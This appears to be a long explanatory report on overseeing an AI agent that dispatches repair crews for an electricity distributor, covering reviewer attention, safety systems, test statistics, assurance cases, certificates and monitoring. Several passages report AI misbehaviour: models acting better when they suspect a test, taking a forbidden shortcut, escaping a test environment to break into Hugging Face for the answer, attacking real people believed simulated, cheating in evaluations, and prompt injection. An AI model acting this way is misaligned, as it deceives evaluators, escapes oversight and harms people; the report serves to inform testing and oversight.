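The middle row assumes that a reviewer is as careful in 7 seconds as in 72, which seems unlikely.

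The distributor could reduce the reviewer's load by sorting requests. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes software that blocks dangerous actions, approves low-risk ones automatically and sends the rest to a person. If such rules settled 5,400 of the 6,000 actions, the reviewer would again have 72 seconds for each of the other 600. If the rules wrongly approved 20 of the 120 errors and the reviewer caught 80% of the other 100, 40 errors would pass, compared with 96 for the hurried reviewer. But nobody would have looked at 20 of those 40, so the distributor would need to test the sorting rules as carefully as the agent.

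The choice of agent also affects how much work people must review. Wang and colleagues cite a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, one system needed people to review 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%. For 600 actions, that would be about 235 reviews compared with 178, a difference that an operator could not see from a vendor's accuracy figure.

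### Do reviewers catch the errors?

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. Much of the experimental evidence comes from medicine. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a study in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with the help of suggested ratings that they believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%.

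People trained in AI can still be misled by its errors. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports a trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. They worked through six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT. Researchers inserted serious errors into the advice shown to one group, and that group scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may still have helped.

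Effort also affects how well people check AI output. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI suggestions on a labelling task and corrected fewer mistakes when a correction took extra work. If control-room staff can approve a switching request with one click but must write a paragraph to refuse it, the distributor is encouraging them to approve.

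These studies tested people who were using advice. Newer experiments test people who supervise agents, and the results vary widely.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the lowest catch rate for human reviewers. The company hired 1,053 testers to work with its coding agent, which asked permission before running commands. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, whereas an automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests.

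Anthropic was justifying a product change that replaced human approval with the automated check, and the testers had no project of their own to protect. But real users also approve 97% of the agent's permission requests. Most of those requests are probably harmless, so this figure alone is weak evidence. The stronger evidence is that users reject 39% of the agent's plans. People may think harder about a whole plan than about each of many small steps. If so, the distributor should ask control-room staff to approve a complete switching sequence, with the reasons for it, before they carry out the individual steps.

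People did better in Yan's experiment, where 113 participants without software backgrounds supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who decided on each action separately allowed 40% of these, while those who set rules in advance allowed about 60%. The participants who set rules had mostly chosen "ask me", then approved the action when asked.

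One likely reason the two experiments' results differ is how often the actions were bad. More than a third were bad in Yan's experiment, whereas Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command in a long run of ordinary ones. A good agent would rarely propose a bad action, so the distributor's staff would be in a situation more like that of Anthropic's testers.

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, studied errors that give no outward sign. Thirty-six people completed programming tasks with a coding agent, which sometimes produced faulty code that still passed the basic checks. Participants found and fixed the fault in 28 of 71 cases. In 34 of the 43 cases they missed, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent an average of 5.8 minutes on the tasks where they missed the fault, compared with 10.8 minutes where they fixed it.

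Participants caught half of the hidden faults that came straight after a visible failure. When one correct task came between the failure and the hidden fault, they caught one in 11. The sample is very small, but the result suggests that alertness fades quickly.

None of these experiments involved trained control-room staff, who may do better at a job they know. If staff caught 14% to 60% of the 12 wrong actions in the 600-action shift, they would approve about five to ten. The distributor could replace this guess with its own staff's detection rate by occasionally planting a wrong switching request that the software would block even if staff approved it. Some laws require human oversight, but a name in the approval log is not evidence that the person would have noticed a mistake.

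### Better approval requests

Many approval requests give the reviewer too little information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging users' files. In 80 of them, the user had turned on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts. In 31 reports, the prompt had shown a command but not its effect on the files.

The request "Close switch 14" has the same fault. A better request would state that closing the switch puts power back on the line by the river, note that crew 4 reported the line clear at 2.40 a.m., and list the homes it will reconnect. *Let the Agent Do It?* also recommends showing whether anyone can undo the action.

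Clearer displays do not always lead to better decisions. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 people, on how to present an agent's work. The final design listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it, but their overall accuracy did not meaningfully improve. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right.

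Warnings on individual answers may help more. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which 72 physicians judged six cases, three of them with flawed AI advice. One group also saw the AI's general accuracy and a traffic-light signal for each case, based on ratings from three other models. That group scored 7.6 percentage points higher, although the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1.4 to 13.9 points. The distributor could add a similar warning to switching requests, but staff might then check requests less carefully when the light was green.

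### Safety systems that the agent cannot alter

To prevent their worst accidents, industrial plants use safety instrumented systems rather than rely on human attention. HSE's *Functional safety*, guidance from Britain's workplace safety regulator, describes these systems as sensors and logic that detect a dangerous condition, plus parts such as valves that bring the plant to a safe state. Equipment can stay in a safe state without endangering anyone. For example, if the pressure in a boiler rises too high, the safety system shuts off the fuel.

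Engineers normally keep the safety system separate from the one that runs the plant day to day. The 61508 Association (2017), an industry group for functional safety standards, explains that separation reduces failures with a common cause. If both systems used the same pressure sensor and it stuck at a normal reading, the controller would keep heating the boiler and the safety system would not detect the rising pressure.

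The protective relay that opened the breaker on the storm night does a similar job on the grid. It measures the current and opens the breaker if the current passes a fixed limit. It works the same way whether the agent is right, wrong or under an attacker's control, as long as the agent cannot change the limit or supply the measurement. Interlocks add a further barrier. Instrumentation Tools' *Trips and Interlocks* explains that they block hazardous actions by a person or a control system. For example, an interlock might stop anyone from closing a switch while a crew's safety earths are connected to the line.

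A live wire on a dry road may draw too little current to trip the relay, so the distributor still needs its rule that a crew must check the line. A line without power is safe for someone walking past but not for a customer who depends on a ventilator at home, so the distributor has to plan for both people when it decides what counts as a safe state.

### When stopping is dangerous

ASD's ACSC and its partners say agents should, by default, stop and refer uncertain cases to a person. That works well for a parts order, but stopping halfway through a switching sequence can be the wrong response.

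Suppose a crew has repaired the damaged line, and the control room wants to move the homes back to it from the neighbouring line without another power cut. Staff close switch A, which connects the repaired line, then open switch B, which disconnects the neighbouring one. In between, both lines feed the same homes. Staff keep this period short because the connected lines form a loop, and current flowing through it can overload one of them. A new fault would also draw current from both lines, possibly more than a breaker can interrupt.

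| Where the sequence stops | What feeds the homes | Safe fallback |
|---|---|---|
| Before staff close A | The neighbouring line | Wait and ask |
| After they close A, before they open B | Both lines | Open B to finish, or reopen A to go back |
| After they open B | The repaired line | None needed |

If the agent submits each step as a separate request and a manager halts it just after staff have closed A, the request to open B never arrives. Experienced staff would notice the loop and open B themselves. If the distributor let the agent operate the switches, there might be nobody following the sequence closely enough to notice.

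The distributor should therefore have staff approve the whole sequence in advance, including the points where it may stop and the way back from each. The control room should keep its own copy of the sequence so that it still has the remaining steps if the agent is halted.

Halting the agent also leaves other work unfinished. At 2 a.m., four crews may be on the road, and only the agent may have been tracking how long each has been working. Dispatchers need an up-to-date list of open jobs that they can read without the agent. ASD's ACSC and its partners also recommend designs that keep part of the system working when another part fails. For example, the agent might lose permission to order parts but keep matching alarms to faults.

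### The December 2025 principles for AI in OT

The most detailed official advice on these questions for industrial systems is *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. CISA and ASD's ACSC published it in December 2025 with agencies from the United States, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It has four principles:

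1. Understand AI. Operators should learn how AI fails, for example by becoming less accurate as a plant changes. They should train staff to check its output by other means, such as voltage readings or their own senses.
2. Consider whether AI suits the task. Operators should ask whether established technology would do the job. If they do buy AI, the contract should let them switch its features off.
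3. Establish governance and assurance. Operators should test AI away from live equipment, then set thresholds of performance and safety below which the plant goes back to non-AI systems.
4. Embed oversight and failsafe practices. Operators should list every AI component and everything that relies on it, log its decisions, and plan how to bypass or replace it.

The agencies write that AI systems such as LLMs "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT environments, because they can invent plausible but false information. They also advise operators to limit AI's active control of equipment unless a person is in the loop, and warn that problems can escalate before staff notice them.

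The distributor has to work out which of its agent's decisions are safety decisions. Restoring power to a repaired line clearly is one, and control-room staff make it. Crew choice is less obviously one, but sending an exhausted crew to a damaged line could get someone killed. Ordinary software should therefore enforce the 12-hour limit and the crew qualifications.

The guidance is voluntary, and it sets no limit on how many decisions one person should review. Operators also need staff to apply it. Utility Dive notes that many infrastructure operators, especially in the water sector, have very small security budgets and no dedicated security staff. These operators may have nobody to object when managers want to adopt AI quickly.

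### When people are too slow

The case for more autonomy is strongest where waiting for a person causes harm. In cyber defence, an intruder may copy files or move to another machine while an agent waits for approval. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) made this concern more concrete in July when it described a test in which OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure its models' hacking ability. The models found a previously unknown software flaw, left the test environment and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to obtain the test's solution.

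In the same statement, the directorate says agents could become a "force multiplier" for defenders. It still recommends approval for high-risk steps, live monitoring, and a way to halt agents and, where necessary, reverse their actions. For example, an operator could let an agent disconnect an infected office laptop at once, since staff can reconnect it in the morning. But a person should normally decide whether to cut the link between the office and the control room, because doing so could leave staff without information they need.

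In Anthropic's experiment, the automated check did far better than the human reviewers, which further supports giving agents more autonomy by replacing routine approvals with a well-tested check, at least for coding. The case for removing people from rare and dangerous decisions is weaker, because the check missed 11% of the dangerous commands and Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure.

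A second AI agent could also check the first agent's actions. ASD's ACSC and its partners suggest that several agents approve actions with moderate stakes, and that a person also approve those with high stakes. Agents built on the same model may share its mistakes, so the checker should use a different model or, where possible, fixed rules.

### Keeping manual skills

Every fallback to manual control depends on people who can still do the work. In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an "irony of automation": the more a machine does, the less practice its operators get, so they are less prepared to take over when it fails. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that the same is happening with AI agents, and that it weakens oversight as well as manual skill. This is a position paper, and much of its evidence comes from other kinds of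 automation and from short studies of AI users.

Dissanayake and colleagues' results support the link between skill and oversight. Advanced programmers resolved 57% of the hidden faults, intermediate ones 39% and beginners 17%. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. The study had only seven advanced programmers and six beginners, so the exact figures are unreliable, but it makes sense that people need to know the work to spot a mistake in it. A dispatcher who has spent five years approving an agent's plans may be worse at judging them than one who used to write plans without an agent.

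Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating staff, training them to recognise fatigue and preserving their skills in the work itself. The distributor could turn the agent off for one ordinary shift a month and have dispatchers handle every fault. It could also run a simulated storm twice a year in which the agent fails at the worst moment, and time how long staff take to regain control. Staff need this practice even in control rooms where rules require them to be certified, because a certificate may date from before the agent arrived. If staff need an hour to take over in the exercises, the distributor should give the agent only tasks that can safely wait an hour.

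## Evidence gathered before an agent is deployed

Reviewers catch only some of an agent's mistakes, so the distributor needs to find as many as it can before the agent sends out its first real crew. Safety standards have long required makers of aircraft, cars and medical devices to do the same. An agent built on a language model can meet some of these standards' requirements, and tests can only partly make up for those it can't meet.

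### What safety standards ask for

IEC 61508 is the general standard for electrical and programmable safety systems, and several industries have adapted it. Engineers first work out what could hurt somebody, how often that would happen without protection, and how much risk is tolerable. They then specify a safety function that reduces the risk to that level. One example is a valve that must open within two seconds when the pressure in a vessel reaches 2.6 bar (IEC, 2022).

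Engineers assign each safety function a safety integrity level (SIL), which limits how often the function may fail dangerously. SILs use one scale for functions that seldom have to act, such as an emergency shutdown, and another for functions that work continuously.

| Level | Chance of failure each time the function has to act | Dangerous failures per hour of continuous work |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
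| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

At the distributor, one hazard is an untrained crew working on a high-voltage line. Suppose the agent would request such a crew once every two years, and the filter that hides unqualified crews fails on one request in 200. An untrained crew would then be sent out about once in 400 years. The filter's failure rate falls in the SIL 2 range. The filter is ordinary software that engineers can check line by line.

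The distributor needs to consider the standard even though its agent runs on the office network. IEC's list of typical safety-related systems includes decision-support tools "where erroneous results affect safety", so even an assistant could fall within the standard's scope.

IEC 61508 requires low failure rates. It also prescribes how people should specify, design, check and change a system, because software fails when somebody has made a mistake, unlike hardware, which wears out at random. IEC cites a British study of 34 control-system incidents, in which the main cause was the specification in 44% of cases and a change made after the system entered service in 20%. A distributor that wrote the wrong rule for its agent would have made a specification error, and good test results would not reveal it.

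Three related standards also grade software by the harm it could do, and demand more evidence at the stricter grades.

| Standard | Field | Grades | Example of a strict demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| DO-178C | Aircraft software | Levels A to E | Tests show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself |
| ISO 26262 | Road vehicles | ASIL A to D, based on severity, exposure and whether the driver could avoid the harm | Engineers inject faults and check the response |
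| IEC 62304 | Medical device software | Classes A to C | Developers document the detailed design of every software unit |

Tuan and Sanyal point out that business AI agents have no comparable standard. If the distributor tried to apply the existing standards, it would get mixed results.

| Demand | Can the outage-response agent meet it? |
|---|---|
| Analyse hazards and write requirements | Yes, and the operating envelope can hold many of the requirements |
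| Inject faults | Yes, in simulated storms |
| Record exactly which version engineers tested | Yes, if the developer lets customers stay on a fixed model version |
| Trace each requirement to the code that fulfils it | Only for the software around the model, since nobody can point to the part of the model that protects the hospital |
| Exercise every decision in the code | Only for the surrounding software, since a model runs much the same arithmetic whatever it decides |
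| Prove that a property always holds | Only for the surrounding software, since proof methods need exact rules for how a system moves from one state to the next |
| Show a long record of safe use | Seldom, since developers replace models too quickly |
| Show a low failure rate | Only as low as the tests can support |

The distributor should therefore enforce its strictest requirements in the surrounding software wherever it can. It has to rely mostly on tests for everything that depends on the model's judgement, such as which of six faults gets the next crew.

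### How many clean runs are enough

Suppose the agent fails on a share *p* of runs, and the runs are independent. The chance that *n* runs in a row all succeed is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If the distributor sees *n* clean runs, it can rule out, with 95% confidence, any failure rate that would have made such a streak less than 5% likely. The borderline rate satisfies:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so:

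*p* ≈ 3/*n*

If the agent handled 2,000 simulated outages without a serious error, its failure rate would be below about 1 in 670. At 200 outages a year, the agent could still make a serious error about every three years. To show that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, the distributor would need about 30,000 simulated outages without a serious error, which is as many outages as it has in 150 years.

Under the same rule, the IEC 61508 levels are hard to reach by testing alone. A function that seldom has to act would need about 30 runs without a failure to support SIL 1 and 30,000 for SIL 4. A function that works continuously would need 34 years without a dangerous failure for SIL 1 and 34,000 years for SIL 4.

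If the agent failed once in 30,000 runs, the upper limit on its failure rate would rise from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 6,300. The distributor would need about 47,000 runs in total, with no second failure, to return the limit to 1 in 10,000. If the vendor fixes the fault, the count should start again, because the earlier runs tested a different agent.

Buyers should also ask how many test campaigns a vendor ran. If 20 vendors each tested an agent that fails on average once in 10,000 runs, about one of them would complete 30,000 runs without a failure by luck. A single vendor that ran 20 such campaigns could also expect about one with no failures, and could publish only that one.

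### Changing conditions and hostile inputs

The 3/*n* rule applies only to the kind of runs that the distributor tested. This is easy to forget with simulators, because they can produce many nearly identical runs. If the distributor made 30,000 runs by varying 300 recorded outages a hundred times each, and the agent's errors depended mainly on the outage, the runs would amount to something closer to 300 independent tests, which could rule out only failure rates above 1 in 100.

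Rare conditions cause a similar problem. Suppose 20 of the 2,000 simulated outages involved two failed substations, and the agent handled all 20 without failing. Its failure rate in that situation could still be as high as 14%. If a bad winter then made such outages 10% of the total, the agent's overall failure rate could be about 1.5%, ten times the limit the tests seemed to establish.

Attackers weaken the inference further because they choose their inputs. Someone might hide an instruction in a supplier's email, hoping the agent will follow it, an attack called prompt injection. If the agent resisted 3,000 randomly chosen attacks, the distributor could rule out a success rate above 1 in 1,000. But at exactly that rate, an attacker who sent 3,000 messages would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attackers would do better, because they learn from failures and can reuse whatever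 works.

Attack tests are still worth running because they find particular weaknesses that the vendor can fix, but they do not give the distributor a failure rate to quote. For harm that an attacker might want to cause, limits that hold even when the model has been fooled are much better evidence.

### Models that suspect a test

The distributor also learns little from tests if the model behaves differently when it thinks it is being tested. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government research body, tests models before release. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), published on 2 December, warns that several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. In one of the institute's tests, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控*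 (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings.

A model can suspect that it is being tested and still behave as it otherwise would. Anthropic's audit looked for cases where this suspicion affected behaviour. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal state reviewed each transcript, and a judge scored how far awareness of a test had shaped a real choice. Mythos 5.2 reached the threshold on this score in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. But cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how the model's behaviour changed, or in which direction.

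A small experiment on a related model, Claude Fable 5.2, did find a large change. For *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the blogger peralice (2026) gave the model a task with a tempting but forbidden shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. Peralice spent a few days on this one artificial task and calls the work very tentative, but operators need this kind of measurement.

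If an agent behaves better when it suspects a test, a clean test record is much weaker evidence. Suppose the outage-response agent completed 30,000 clean runs but suspected a test in 96% of them. Only the other 1,200 runs would show how it behaves without that suspicion, and they would support a limit of 1 in 400 on its failure rate instead of 1 in 10,000. The 96% figure comes from a test of alignment, and a simulated outage may arouse less suspicion, so the distributor would have to measure how often its own agent suspects a test.

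Suspecting a test can also make a model behave worse. During a UK AISI cybersecurity test in July 2026, an earlier model, Mythos 5, tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. An outage-response agent that mistook a real storm for an exercise might take risks with real crews.

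Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model thought the situation was simulated. Good behaviour deserves only moderate weight, because a model that suspects it is being tested has a reason to behave well.

Evaluators are trying to make tests harder to recognise. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested whether models would sabotage safety research while working as assistants in a simulated AI company. They found that models could tell such tests from real use. UK AISI has built a tool that imitates real deployments more closely. The evaluator Apollo Research (2026) argues that outside testers need access to a model's internals, since a model may suspect a test without writing anything about it. An electricity distributor is unlikely to get that access, so it depends on the developer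 or a public institute for this evidence.

The distributor itself can run the same 500 storms twice, once with a line stating that this is an exercise, and compare the results. If the agent does better with the line, the ordinary test results probably overstate its performance too. The distributor can also run the agent in shadow mode on live alarms, though the agent may still notice something odd, since the crews it "sends" never arrive.

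Specification gaming can inflate test results too, whether or not the model suspects it is being tested. UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations. Scoring should therefore use the simulator's record of where the crews went and which homes got their power back, not the agent's account of what it did.

### Writing tests from an industry's rules

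Somebody also has to think of the scenarios. Tuan and Sanyal's June 2026 study asked whether a language model writes better tests when it has an ontology, a structured description of an industry's roles, rules and measures. They compared four ways of prompting the model:

- Plain: the agent's role and the name of the industry.
- Personas: five types of user crossed with six categories of scenario.
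- Retrieved text: eight passages taken from the ontology.
- Full ontology: the whole structure, with 30% of the regulatory rules held back so that the model could not simply copy them.

They did this for three industries in the United States and two in Vietnam, partly because models have seen few Vietnamese statutes. Each method produced three sets of 30 scenarios per industry, for a total of 1,800. The main measure was how many of 25 legal requirements per industry at least one scenario tested. These are the results with Claude Sonnet 4 as the writer:

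| Industry | Plain | Personas | Retrieved text | Full ontology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US financial technology | 40% | 32% | 37% | 39% |
| US insurance | 39% | 35% | 41% | 39% |
| US healthcare | 31% | 33% | 36% | 59% |
| Vietnamese banking | 53% | 37% | 57% | 49% |
| Vietnamese insurance | 40% | 28% | 51% | 56% |
| Average | 41% | 33% | 45% | 48% |

The full ontology clearly beat personas, which Tuan and Sanyal describe as the dominant commercial method, but its lead over the other two methods was not statistically significant. Most of that lead came from healthcare, and across the other four industries the retrieved text did slightly better. In repeat experiments with Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 2.5 72B, the full ontology covered 40% and 30% of requirements, respectively, and again beat personas by more than ten percentage points.

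Better coverage did not mean the tests found more faults. Tuan and Sanyal planted 25 faults in agents' instructions, such as a wrong legal threshold. In the Claude experiment, tests from the full ontology exposed 40% of them, the lowest share of the four methods, although the differences between methods were not significant. With the other two models, tests from the full ontology exposed 51% and 56%.

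The study has other weaknesses. Claude Sonnet 4 judged all the results, including those for its own scenarios. One author designed both the ontology and the checklist, and Tuan founded the company that sells the platform. The proposed software gate, which would block agents that fail, was still a design. No agent in the study passed the 95% of scenarios needed for approval.

Even so, the coverage figures are a useful warning. If the distributor had 60 rules for its agent and its tests covered 48% of them, a perfect score would leave 31 rules untested. The distributor could find this gap without an ontology by listing its rules and matching each to at least one test. Experienced dispatchers could add situations that no rule mentions.

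### Scoring the controls with CAGE-1

Another way to judge an agent before deployment is to examine the controls around it. *CAGE-1* (Sure, 2026) proposes scoring these from 0 to 4 on each of 12 dimensions, including authority, memory, tool safety, human oversight and behaviour on failure.

The distributor's 12-hour work limit for each crew illustrates the scale. The limit would score 0 if nobody had written it down or applied it, and 1 if a supervisor checked hours by hand. It would score 2 if it were a written rule without consistent automation, and 3 if software blocked any dispatch that would exceed it. A score of 4 would also require the distributor to monitor the control, keep evidence of each decision and be able to replay it. Sure recommends at least a 3 on every high-risk dimension before an agent goes live.

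CAGE-1 emphasizes proof that a control worked before an action took effect. In Sure's main example, a finance agent prepares a $75,000 payment, but payments above $50,000 need further approval. The software holds the payment and records why. After a manager approves it, evaluators replay the request to check that it now goes through.

The example includes scores with and without the controls, but Sure invented the case to illustrate the method. No trial results have been published, and Sure suggests that organisations try the method on three to five agents first. CAGE-1 may work well as a checklist, but nobody has shown that agents with high scores cause less harm. The scores are also a poor measure of judgement, because an agent could have excellent controls and still send crews to the wrong faults first.

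### An assurance case for the outage-response agent

The distributor's assurance case can draw on all these kinds of evidence. It might begin with the claim that "the agent can dispatch on-shift crews to faults on our own lines, with up to ten faults open, at no greater risk to crews and the public than when dispatchers do it." The evidence below is invented.

| Supporting claim | Evidence | Remaining doubt |
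|---|---|---|
| The agent cannot send an unqualified or overworked crew | Engineers reviewed the filter's code and tested every branch | The roster may list the wrong qualifications or hours |
| The agent seldom makes a serious mistake in choosing where to send crews | 2,000 simulated outages without one, so a rate below about 1 in 670 | Only 20 involved two failed substations |
| The agent stops safely outside its limits | In 300 runs with planted faults, it handed over every time | Several faults at once may behave differently |
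| Outsiders cannot use the agent to put crews in danger | Testers found four weaknesses, the vendor fixed them, and the filter held throughout | Attackers may find others |
| Dispatchers can take over | In two exercises, they regained control within 15 minutes | Both exercises took place by day |
| The agent behaves in real storms as it did in simulated ones | 90 real outages in shadow mode without a serious mistake | The sample is small, and its dispatches had no effect |

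The argument is most vulnerable at the last claim, because the evidence for the second and third claims depends on it. Ninety outages without a failure can only support a claim that the failure rate is below about 1 in 30, compared with 1 in 670 from the simulator. To use the simulator's figure, the distributor has to argue that its simulated storms resemble real ones closely enough, and that the agent does not behave better when it detects signs that it is in a simulation.

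The case also needs data on how often dispatchers make serious mistakes. Its main claim compares the agent with them, so evidence about the agent alone could not support it.

If the distributor cannot strengthen the weakest part of its case, it can make a smaller claim. It might let the agent dispatch crews alone only when three or fewer faults are open, and have a dispatcher confirm each choice in bigger storms. The distributor could continue shadow mode for the bigger storms until it has enough evidence to extend the agent's authority. The case should also name the model version, since an update would require new tests.

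AI developers have begun to publish similar arguments about their models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) makes eight main claims about the risk of misaligned behaviour in high-stakes settings, including that the company's models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities. It acknowledges that the models may suspect they are being tested more often than the company believes. The distributor could cite such a report as background on the model, but it contains no evidence about choosing repair crews.

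Outside review makes such an argument more credible, but how much depends on what the reviewers can see. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assesses Anthropic's argument on behalf of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. The reviewers worked only from the company's internal report, and Anthropic had the right to redact or veto their review. It made no redactions, and the reviewers kept all their conclusions. The distributor should give its own reviewers the raw test records and let them publish what they find.

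### What a certificate proves

Vendors may offer a certificate for ISO/IEC 42001 in place of some of this work. This international standard covers AI management systems, the policies and processes an organisation uses to govern its AI. The certificate shows that an auditor found such a system in place, after checking, for example, that the vendor assesses risks, assigns responsibility and deals with complaints. This makes careless development less likely, but a well-run vendor can still sell an agent that is unsuitable for a particular job.

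AIUC-1 is closer to what the distributor needs because it specifically covers AI agents. It comes from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that connects certification with insurance. Auditors examine the vendor's controls in areas such as security, safety and reliability, and the scheme includes technical tests of the agent itself. The link to insurance gives the company some reason to be strict, since insurers lose money when certified agents fail. But the company also earns money from certification, and insurers care mainly about losses they would have to cover.

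Neither certificate can show that the agent will choose the right crew on this distributor's network, because the vendor's auditors have not seen the distributor's roster, permissions or storm conditions. Their tests also provide no failure rate that the distributor could use in its assurance case, unless the auditors used a simulator that resembles its grid. An IEC 61508 certificate for a pressure sensor is more informative in this respect, because it covers a narrow function and states a limit on dangerous failures.

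Tuan and Sanyal propose a more specific certificate for agents. It would list the operating envelope, the test scenarios and every result, and carry a digital signature tied to one version of the code, the model and the rules. Changing any of these would invalidate it. No such scheme is in general use, but the distributor could ask its vendor which version the auditors tested, with which tools, in what scenarios, and how often it failed.

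## Monitoring, updates and incidents after deployment

The distributor tested its agent with one model, one set of tools and one roster. All of these can change without anyone at the distributor deciding to change the agent, so the evidence gathered before launch may soon describe a different system from the one in use.

### Why approval at launch expires

*Toward Continuous Assurance for the Democratization of AI Agent Creation in Industry* (Levy and Berger, 2026) describes an agent that non-engineers built in the legal department of a large aerospace company. When it began to handle sensitive work, somebody asked how anyone would find out if it stopped working correctly and who would get the alert, and nobody knew. Such an agent looks like a spreadsheet to its users, but it depends on models, data sources and permissions that other people keep changing.

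The outage-response agent could drift away from what the distributor approved in several ways.

| Change | Example at the distributor | Why staff may not notice |
|---|---|---|
| The developer replaces the model | The new model ranks crews by straight-line distance, where the old one used driving time | The plans still read well |
| A tool's interface changes | An update reverses the priority scale for work orders, so 1 now means least urgent | The agent still gets an order number back |
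| Data go stale | The copy of the roster stops refreshing at 6 p.m. | An old roster looks like a new one |
| Permissions grow | Managers raise the order limit from $5,000 to $8,000, then $12,000, then $20,000 | Each increase had a good reason |
| Other agents come to depend on the output | A customer-service agent starts texting the agent's repair estimates to customers | The outage-response agent itself has not changed |

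In the last example, the estimates began as rough notes for dispatchers, so the distributor never tested them carefully. Now a customer with a ventilator may rely on an estimate when deciding whether to leave home.

After a model change, the distributor could rerun its 2,000 simulated outages fairly quickly. But it had 200 real outages a year, so collecting the 90 used in shadow mode took more than five months. The developer might replace the model again before the distributor had collected a new set.

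### Checking that the agent is still ready

Continuous assurance means checking repeatedly, while an agent is in use, that the conditions for trusting it still hold. Levy and Berger published a five-element framework for this in July 2026, designed for office agents built by non-engineers. Much of the framework is also useful to the distributor, because its engineers cannot see inside the vendor's product.

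Suppose the developer replaces the model on a Tuesday.

1. **Dependency map.** This lists everything the agent needs and everything that uses its output. The distributor's map shows that the parts helper runs on the same model, so both agents have changed at once.
2. **Readiness contract.** This sets the minimum conditions for using the agent, such as access to a current roster.
3. **Scheduled checks.** Software tests the contract at fixed times and after any relevant change. On Tuesday night, it detects an unfamiliar model version and runs 20 standard outages.
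4. **Diagnosis.** The software sorts each failure into one of nine classes, which include model, tool, permission and ownership failures, and estimates its impact. In all 20 outages, the agent sends nobody. The new model writes a line's voltage as "11 kV", but the filter for crew qualifications expects "11000", so it hides every crew. This is an output failure, and a severe one.
5. **Escalation.** This belongs to what Levy and Berger call lifecycle governance, which also covers who owns the agent and when to retire it. The alert goes to the agent's owner and the duty manager, and dispatchers choose the crews until the vendor fixes the format.

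Levy and Berger illustrate the readiness contract with an agent that extracts information from technical documents. The contract's five conditions have close equivalents at the distributor.

| Document agent | Outage-response agent |
|---|---|
| The source documents are reachable | The alarm feed and roster are reachable |
| Typical searches return current, relevant material | The roster shows tonight's shift, and alarm data is less than two minutes old |
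| Tools run and return the expected fields | A test work order comes back with a number, place and priority |
| The output has the required structure | Each dispatch gives the line, voltage and crew in the format the filter expects |
| The agent has a valid owner and escalation path | The duty manager answers a test alert |

Once the vendor has fixed the voltage format, the agent might meet all five conditions and still make bad decisions. For example, if the new model ranks crews by straight-line distance, it may choose one on the far side of the river when the bridge is closed. The checks would reveal this only if one of the 20 standard outages required a detour. Levy and Berger say that their framework aims to detect operational failures before people rely on the results, not to prove an agent's answers correct.

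More frequent checks find problems sooner, but they cost more and create more noise. Levy and Berger therefore recommend light checks for informal office tools and stricter contracts for agents in regular operational work.

### A comparison with Trustworthy AI Posture

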